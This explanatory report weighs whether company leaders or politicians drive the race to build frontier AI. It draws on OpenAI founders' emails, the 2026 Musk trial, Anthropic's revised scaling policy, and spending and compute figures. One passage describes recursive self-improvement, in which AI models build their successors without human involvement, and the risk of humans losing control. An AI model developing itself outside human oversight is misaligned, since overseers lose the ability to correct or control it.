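# Whether tech company leaders or politicians drive the race to build frontier AI

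## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, executives, politicians and journalists have described this work as a race, often between the United States and China. Many people who want it to slow down say instead that a few company leaders are racing one another, while governments mostly want AI for surveillance, weapons and economic growth. Others reply that governments are racing too, or that governments now set the pace, regardless of who started the race. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants a slowdown has to know whom to ask for it.

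### Terms

Most people think of the race's goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a system that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Narrow use means using AI for one set task, such as recognising faces or guiding a drone. Companies train and run their models on compute, meaning chips and data centres, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

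Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would choose to without rivals. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals, so speed alone doesn't prove that it is racing. For example, a company is racing if its managers cut a safety test short because a competitor is about to release a model, but not if it expands because customers keep buying.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI more narrowly, as conduct "primarily driven by the goal to speed up one's AI development" and reach AGI first. A racer's priorities, on this definition, are to avoid any rule that would slow its own work and to slow everyone else's. They add that a race needs an end point, which is why there is no GDP race. For AGI the end point is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate everybody else. The definition therefore excludes competition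 to sell more chatbots and competition in diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, army and administration.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning of people who favour racing as a game with made-up payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture is wrong because it leaves out most of the danger and ignores how one side's choice affects the other's. They also attribute four assumptions to people who favour racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and, the assumption in dispute here, that some other actor is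 racing or soon will.

### Two contests and one claim about them

"The AI race" refers to two contests, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and, by several chief executives' own account, AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts about five companies in the first contest ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and two superpowers in the second, and calls both barely controlled. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already described industry groups competing for a small pool of researchers while states such as China announced plans for global leadership.

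The claim that company leaders drive the race implies that rivalry between the companies fuels rivalry between the superpowers. Ferguson thinks the influence runs the other way, and that calmer relations between the superpowers would leave the US companies with less need for "mafia-like behavior".

The strongest published form of the claim comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the second author of the 2018 paper, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the actual race to AGI is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote it at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage saying that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed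 and promoted by US-associated actors". Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that US companies run the race and use the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it.

The claim about who is racing is separate from the claim about who started the story of a race, and either could be false while the other is true. Companies might invent a race to win subsidies, and governments might then believe them and start racing. People who profit from a warning might also be right. US arms makers gained from alarm about Soviet missiles, which were real even though some of the alarm was exaggerated.

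The claim is also narrower than the version that circulates among campaigners. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will compete in AI as they do elsewhere, and they report that a wish to secure an AGI lead over China helped shape policy under President Biden. But they deny that China was racing to AGI when they wrote.

That concession leaves room for the first rival view, that states are racing too. The White House began its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", according to the Homeland Security News Wire article *The AI Race Isn't Real*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to acquire AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. On the Chinese side, Washington Examiner's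 *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game* argues that the Communist Party can organise the entire effort from above, even though it relies on companies. Evidence that China is not racing would not show that the US government isn't, because a government can race against an opponent it wrongly believes to be racing.

The second rival view accepts that companies started the race but holds that states now keep it fast. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes US technology controls and China's escalating response as feeding each other. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the contest has spread into global supply chains and held back international work on AI safety. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that framing AI development as an arms race also wins US firms patronage from their own government.

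Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept much of that. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* warns, in part, that the story may become self-fulfilling, and *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, repeats the point. The difference between the claim and this second rival is therefore partly about timing, and evidence from early 2025 cannot settle what drives the race at the end of 2026.

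### Four roles

"Main driver" can mean at least four things. The initiator started the race, the funder pays for it, an accelerator makes it faster than it would otherwise be, and a veto holder could slow or stop it on its own. Several actors can be accelerators at once.

The US-Soviet race to the Moon shows that different people can start, fund, carry out and end a race. The Soviet Union opened the contest in space by launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957. President Kennedy turned it into a race to the Moon in 1961 and set a deadline. Taxpayers funded the US side through the space agency NASA, and companies such as Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman built most of the rocket and spacecraft. These companies had good reason to want the programme to continue, but only presidents and Congress could launch, fund or cancel it, and budget cuts ended it early after the first landings.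 The Soviet leadership did not approve a plan to land a cosmonaut until 1964, so for about three years the United States was racing a country that had not formally committed to a Moon landing.

In January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling a new model from DeepSeek AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). The comparison with the space race is imperfect. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, points out that public money and research drove the earlier US advances in nuclear physics, space and the internet, whereas private firms are now the largest drivers of AI. A company that raises its own money and picks its own goal could be driving the race in a way that Grumman, which built the lunar module for NASA, was not.

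The veto holder is the hardest of the four to identify. Any company can stop its own work, but it can't stop the race if the others carry on. A government with authority over all the companies on its soil comes closer, though it has no authority over foreign ones. A government may also hold a veto without driving the race in the ordinary sense. Ferguson describes the absence of AI regulation in the United States as a "conscious decision" by the government. If that is right, the government is among those to persuade, even if it never started, funded or hurried the race.

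### Where tech leaders and politicians overlap

It is harder to tell whether tech leaders or politicians drive the race because, in Washington, they are often the same people. Transformer lists several examples. David Sacks, President Trump's first White House AI "czar", is an investor with holdings in several AI companies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior AI appointees, came from the AI company Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance once worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The overlap predates Trump's second term. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

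Ferguson describes a case that is hard to classify. In May 2026 the White House postponed an executive order to set up voluntary government reviews of new models, reportedly because Sacks, who had by then left his post, opposed it. Trump told reporters that the order might hinder the US lead over China. The postponement could be seen as a politician's decision, an investor's decision, or the effect of the race narrative on both men.

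The difficulty is different in China, because companies there answer to the Party. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves technologies with both civilian and military uses quickly to the armed forces. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke interpret an April 2025 law promising private businesses stronger rights as a sign of looser control. When the head of a Chinese AI company announces a plan to build AGI, the announcement alone does not show whether the plan is a private ambition, one that officials tolerate, or something they like to hear.

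A workable rule is to attribute each act to the office whose power made it possible. An executive order then counts as an act of state, no matter who argued for it. Because this rule ignores persuasion, it makes companies look weaker than they are, so lobbying needs to be assessed separately.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Leaders' own statements are plentiful but weak evidence. They show what a chief executive wants others to believe and sometimes what the executive believes, but outsiders can't use them to tell conviction from salesmanship, because both lead people to say the same things. Transformer acknowledges that some of those who warn about China are true believers, while others want contracts or looser rules. A statement that hurts the speaker's interests deserves more weight, but outsiders are bad at judging that harm. For instance, a call for regulation may hurt a leading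 company less than its smaller competitors.

Money and compute are harder to fake. They show who the funder is almost by definition, and they narrow down who could be racing at all, since nobody can train a frontier model without a great many chips. But they don't show motive, because a data centre can serve paying customers this year and train a successor model the next. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

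Official documents record what a government has committed itself to, which may differ from what it funds or builds. What they leave out is even harder to interpret. The absence of the term AGI from a national plan could equally mean that leaders have no interest in AGI or that they prefer not to discuss it. What officials say in private can also differ from what they publish. Amadori and colleagues quote reporters from the news outlet Axios as saying that Biden administration officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that in background conversations everything came back to keeping China from winning.

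Decisions are better evidence than plans, but the same decision can support opposite conclusions. Export controls, which governments use to limit sales of chips, chip-making tools or models abroad, are one example. Slowing a rival is one of the two priorities in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, so tight controls look like racing. Rendall and colleagues accordingly take the repeated loosening of US chip controls as a sign that the US government has not raced consistently. Sacks, who has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, would count the chip sales that this loosening allows as winning.

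Military and police use of AI shows what governments do rather than what they announce. Narrow uses, however, are poor evidence of their interest in AGI. An army can buy thousands of drones that recognise targets without caring whether anyone builds a general intelligence. This distinction is less clear now that armed forces also use frontier models. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude supported US operations in Iran. An unknown share of military and police use is also secret.

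Lobbying records show who spent money on a policy and which arguments they used, but not whether the spending changed anyone's mind. A senator who already feared China would have voted the same way without the lobbying. Research on how the industry spread the race narrative has another weakness because it comes from few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the study behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues, a group that includes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cite Ó hÉigeartaigh repeatedly. These works are therefore less independent than they appear, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Transformer also discloses that its main funder once made a $30 million grant to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic.

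The best evidence of who is accelerating the race and who could stop it is how people acted when somebody proposed a slowdown, as happened in 2026. Such actions can lose people money, position or votes, but they still need interpreting. An offer to slow down if everyone else does carries little risk when the person making it expects a refusal. A chief executive who carries on may be eager or may be afraid of a rival, and the two look the same from outside. The difference matters because somebody would have to restrain an eager executive, while a frightened one might stop unprompted once the rival did.

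## What company leaders have said and done about racing

Private emails between OpenAI's founders are some of the best evidence of why company leaders began to race. From 2015, the founders wrote to one another about the rival they feared, which was nearly always Google, and what it would take to beat it. Many of these emails became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought in 2024 and that went to trial in spring 2026.

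### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, when few researchers took that goal seriously and the company had hardly any competitors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons OpenAI was founded.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, with start-up-like pay for the researchers, and promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails'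 *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which is only a few lines long and includes no evidence from Altman that Google was close to AGI. His case depends on the claim that somebody will build AI regardless, and founding another laboratory makes that more likely.

Musk gave a more personal reason in court, testifying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (ABC News, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). That account flatters him, but his emails from the time fit it. In a November 2015 email, later a trial exhibit, he suggested calling the new laboratory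 "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" (The Verge, 2026, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*).

Musk also told his co-founders in February 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. OpenAI (2024) published the email in its own selection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Overestimating rivals is prudent for a single company, but if every company does it, each one believes it is further behind than it is, and all of them hurry.

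Fear of Google soon became a reason for OpenAI to raise money. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, followed by an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that December he wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In October 2020 Altman defended OpenAI's deal with Microsoft by telling Musk that without many billions of dollars OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind", Google's other laboratory.

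In their correspondence, OpenAI's founders saw Google as the company to beat and barely mentioned China. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He was worried about theft rather than about a Chinese laboratory getting there first. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied with a plan in three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". So at least one founder expected a state to step in eventually. Outside this correspondence, Altman raised the idea of a Chinese AGI project in a pitch that year.

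OpenAI's public language had changed by December 2024, when it released those emails and wrote in the accompanying post that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The change may have been sincere, because Chinese laboratories were much stronger in 2024 than in 2017. But it suggests that OpenAI's founders were racing Google before they had much reason to race China.

### What the 2026 trial added

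The most important emails were public before the trial, and the new exhibits and testimony mostly showed how intense the rivalry had been. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an aide who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, texted him that slowing Hassabis down was the "only nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted that he could do it "in a meaningful way". Zilis was privately proposing to slow a competitor, and slowing everyone else is half of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. According to the website Digitpatrox, Brockman testified that Musk had asked at an early dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

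Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of the testimony, Musk said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster. Members of the safety staff objected, and when Achiam called a race to AGI unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam works for OpenAI and holds more than $10 million in its equity, but Musk expressed the same impatience in emails from January 2018.

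The court never ruled on anyone's motives. On 18 May the jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as the Miami Herald points out. The exhibits are also a selection, and both sides had something to gain from emphasising Google, since it helped Musk show that he had given money for a public-spirited purpose and helped OpenAI show why it needed investors. That may make Google seem more important in the record than it was at the time, but it can hardly account for five years of messages.

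Governments are nearly absent from this history. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that for-profit corporations run by people like Musk and Altman are developing a hugely important technology, "and not as the part of some government-led initiative".

### How each company gave the next a reason

After the quarrel with Musk, two colleagues gave Achiam a trophy bearing a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". One of them was Dario Amodei, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI leaders, seven people in total according to CBS News (2026), founded Anthropic. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that they had disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and commercialised its models. They thought OpenAI was not careful enough and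 responded by starting another AI company, much as Altman had responded to Google. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back from general release, partly to protect its reputation. In February 2023 it announced a public chatbot, Bard, and in April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". This is one of the clearest cases of racing because Google's conduct before ChatGPT gives some idea of how fast it would have moved without a rival.

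Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. "Despite these risks," the judge in his lawsuit told the lawyers, Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". That May, he demanded deeper staff cuts at Twitter, which he had bought the previous year, but wrote in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails that GPU purchases were "necessary".

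In summer 2025, Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and tried to hire researchers from competitors, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In September he told the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that being too slow was the greater risk. He has also made a safety argument for competition, saying in January 2025 that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it" (quoted in Pillay (2025), *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). Musk and Altman held a similar belief about Google in 2015, and both views support building another competitor.

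In January 2026, Microsoft's product leaders were reportedly worried that Anthropic's Claude could operate Microsoft's applications better than Microsoft's assistant could, and Nadella was pushing employees to speed up, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Pillay that there had been "multiple instances" of teams having to cut corners and skip steps to launch before a competitor. She named no company, but she was describing racing in the strict sense.

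American companies have also reacted to a Chinese release. After DeepSeek's new model drew wide attention in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". But he was still responding to a company's product, and he called it invigorating to have a new competitor.

### Promises to yield or to pause

If leaders race only because they fear someone worse will win, they should be willing to stop when they don't have that fear. Two companies have said something like this in writing.

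In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it considered advocacy alone insufficient. OpenAI would therefore be trying to stay ahead of any project it might have to assist.

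In January 2026 Amodei estimated that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. If he was right, some project may already have been near the time limit in OpenAI's charter, and Anthropic at least claimed to be safety-conscious. OpenAI kept competing. In April it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, Euronews (2026) reports. OpenAI described itself as "a much larger force in the world" than a few years earlier. Only OpenAI could decide when its promise to step aside applied, so the promise committed the company to little, and its omission is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it might seem.

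Anthropic made a more substantial commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also blamed governments, saying that policy had shifted towards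 "AI competitiveness and economic growth", Firstpost reports.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a new capability level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also show that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic relax its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the second version of the policy widened this to cover any competitor about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour. But they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation,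 since by its own reasoning only rules that bind everyone would solve the problem.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. One would expect these terms from a company that races out of fear, but an eager company could also accept them, because both situations may be rare and Anthropic itself decides whether they apply.

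In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that began, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people have signed it. They accuse Anthropic of weakening its commitments, lobbying for self-serving rules, and racing towards superintelligence. The nonprofit's commentary, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic has warned that this could increase the risk of humans losing control. But it told investors that its accelerated development was "strengthening our leadership position", and its share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

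The filing is useful evidence because misleading investors carries legal risk, although companies also write such documents to make their shares attractive. The 1,000 signatures can't all be counted as support for a slowdown, because the signers include a co-founder of xAI and prominent supporters of faster AI development.

### Would other leaders have done the same?

This evidence shows that company leaders raced, and that for years they mostly named one another as the reason. It doesn't yet show that company leaders are the cause of the race, because a leader driven by ambition would blame rivals as readily as one driven by fear. By 2025 Amodei was also naming states. He said that if Anthropic built too fast, humanity might lose control, and that if it built too slowly, "then the authoritarian countries could win".

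A company can benefit from warning about AI as much as from boasting about it. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes experts who think both companies, shortly before selling shares, were seeking public favour and influence over the rules that govern them. In 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". Albergotti, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

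Their conduct partly supports Albergotti. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing its own chips, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. The two lists can both be accurate, because Anthropic has given up money for safety but has been much less willing to give up its position as a leading developer.

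Many people therefore think that the leaders' personalities hardly matter, because capital, competition and talent drive the race and anyone who took over one of these companies would soon behave like the person they had replaced. The emails offer a good deal of support for this view. In June 2017 Sutskever explained that an academic laboratory could once compete with Google, because a big cluster of chips only let a team run more experiments. New methods then made it possible to run a single experiment 100 times larger, and the smallest cluster that could compete grew by a factor of 10 to 100. After that, staying at the frontier took more money than donors would supply. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* says that the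 founders' fear of AGI in the hands of a single organisation pushed them to seek the capital that created today's arms race.

A company that slows down also risks losing its best people to one that hasn't. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the press release announcing OpenAI was to attract talent, and in 2017 he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla. The advantage of being first also encourages haste. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a "very big advantage" and a growing lead.

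OpenAI came close to testing the theory in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and soon appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The staff were demanding his return, not a faster pace, and many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The episode shows that employees and investors can overrule a board, but not what would have happened if Altman himself had asked them to slow down.

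The structural view is weakest at explaining how the race began. Nobody had to found a competitor to Google in 2015, since no customers were asking for one and there were no shareholders to satisfy. By Musk's account, Google had the field largely to itself, and a few wealthy people with unusual beliefs about AGI founded OpenAI because they decided Google needed a rival. Anthropic's founders in 2021 and Musk, when he founded xAI in 2023, also had other options. These leaders partly created the competition that now constrains them.

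They also have more freedom than most executives. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. An independent trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, even now that the company is public. Apple, which is as rich as any of the competitors, reportedly tried to license Claude for its assistant Siri. Investors don't always reward speed. In one week of January 2026, Meta and Microsoft both announced more AI spending than analysts had expected. Meta's shares rose 11% after it beat revenue forecasts, while Microsoft's fell 11% after it reported slowing growth in its cloud business. One week of share prices is weak evidence, but investors seem to have cared more about income than about the race.

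The most recent counterexample comes from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. He did not claim that his rivals had agreed to do the same, and he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A chief executive can evidently slow one company for a while. The structural argument applies much more strongly to a long halt by one company alone, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if the leaders of all five or so companies changed course together.

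## Who pays for frontier AI and who owns the computing power

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spend $10 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment about every five days. That is more than Sutskever once thought AGI might ever need. Whoever funds the race could presumably slow it by spending less.

### What the companies spend

By early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. By late October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, a range that Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* by adding up their forecasts to investors. The upper figure consists of $220 billion from Amazon, $205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $145 billion from Meta. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes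 xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more, bringing the total for the five companies to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

These sums are capital spending, meaning money for buildings and equipment, and they overstate what goes into frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent from July to September. The companies also use their AI chips to choose advertisements, answer search queries and serve cloud customers whose work doesn't involve frontier models.

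Five leading developers used roughly three-tenths of the world's AI compute in December 2025, according to estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers compute that the developers owned or rented, and draws on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and Epoch AI's own analysis of large data centres. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The total is about 6.1 million, out of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's other estimates imply for the world. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. Not all of this compute goes into new models. In 2025 OpenAI used about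 half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve its users.

Most of the spending is therefore not part of a race in the strict sense, and the companies don't present it to investors that way. Fitzgerald counts how often managers mention superintelligence when they announce results, and in October there were no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet. Amazon's managers talked about demand instead, predicting that cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. This doesn't rule out other motives, because investors are the audience most likely to prefer that explanation. But the demand is real. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to about $31 billion a quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

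Until recently the companies could pay out of their profits, but that is changing. Over the year to September, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Outside investors are starting to fund the build-out more directly, and some are nervous. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

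Investors could slow the build-out by refusing to put up more money, though probably not quickly. Alphabet had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### What the US government spends

The White House reports federal AI research spending to Congress every year. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists about $4.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or $3.3 billion without the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA. The count is generous because it includes the AI-related part of programmes that are mainly about something else, such as robotics or data management.

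For 2026 the White House requested less, about $2.8 billion in total and $2.2 billion without defence. Congress didn't accept the wider cuts to science. It gave all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested, and gave the National Science Foundation more than twice what he had requested. The 2025 figures are therefore probably a better guide to actual spending than the 2026 request.

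Federal plans for 2027 would change little. The White House requested $655 million for AI at the National Science Foundation and $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Kratsios also promised $5 billion for AI in science, but Scientific American reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other existing agencies.

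How far private spending exceeds public spending depends on what one counts:

| Private spending | Federal spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026: $740 billion | Civilian AI research, 2026 request: $2.2 billion | 740 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 340 |
| The same | Civilian AI research, 2025: $3.3 billion | 740 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 220 |
| The same | Civilian and military AI research, 2025: $4.2 billion | 740 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 180 |
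| Three-tenths of it, as a guess at the frontier share: $222 billion | The same | 222 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 50 |
| OpenAI's compute for research and training, 2026: $25 billion | The same | 25 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 6 |

The first three ratios compare unlike things, because one side is mostly equipment and the other is research. The last row is the fairest comparison. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and if it again uses half for research and training, it will spend six times as much on them as the federal government spent on AI research in 2025. None of the ratios includes what the Pentagon pays for AI systems it buys and uses, but even so, the US government can't plausibly be called the main funder of frontier AI.

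### Who owns the chips

Governments used to own the largest computers suitable for AI. In 2019 the largest was Summit, a $200 million supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with about 28,000 AI chips. By March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the total computing performance in its dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers about 500 machines that started up between 2019 and 2025, which the researchers found through web searches, existing lists and company announcements. They included systems with AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, and classified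 each owner as private, public or mixed.

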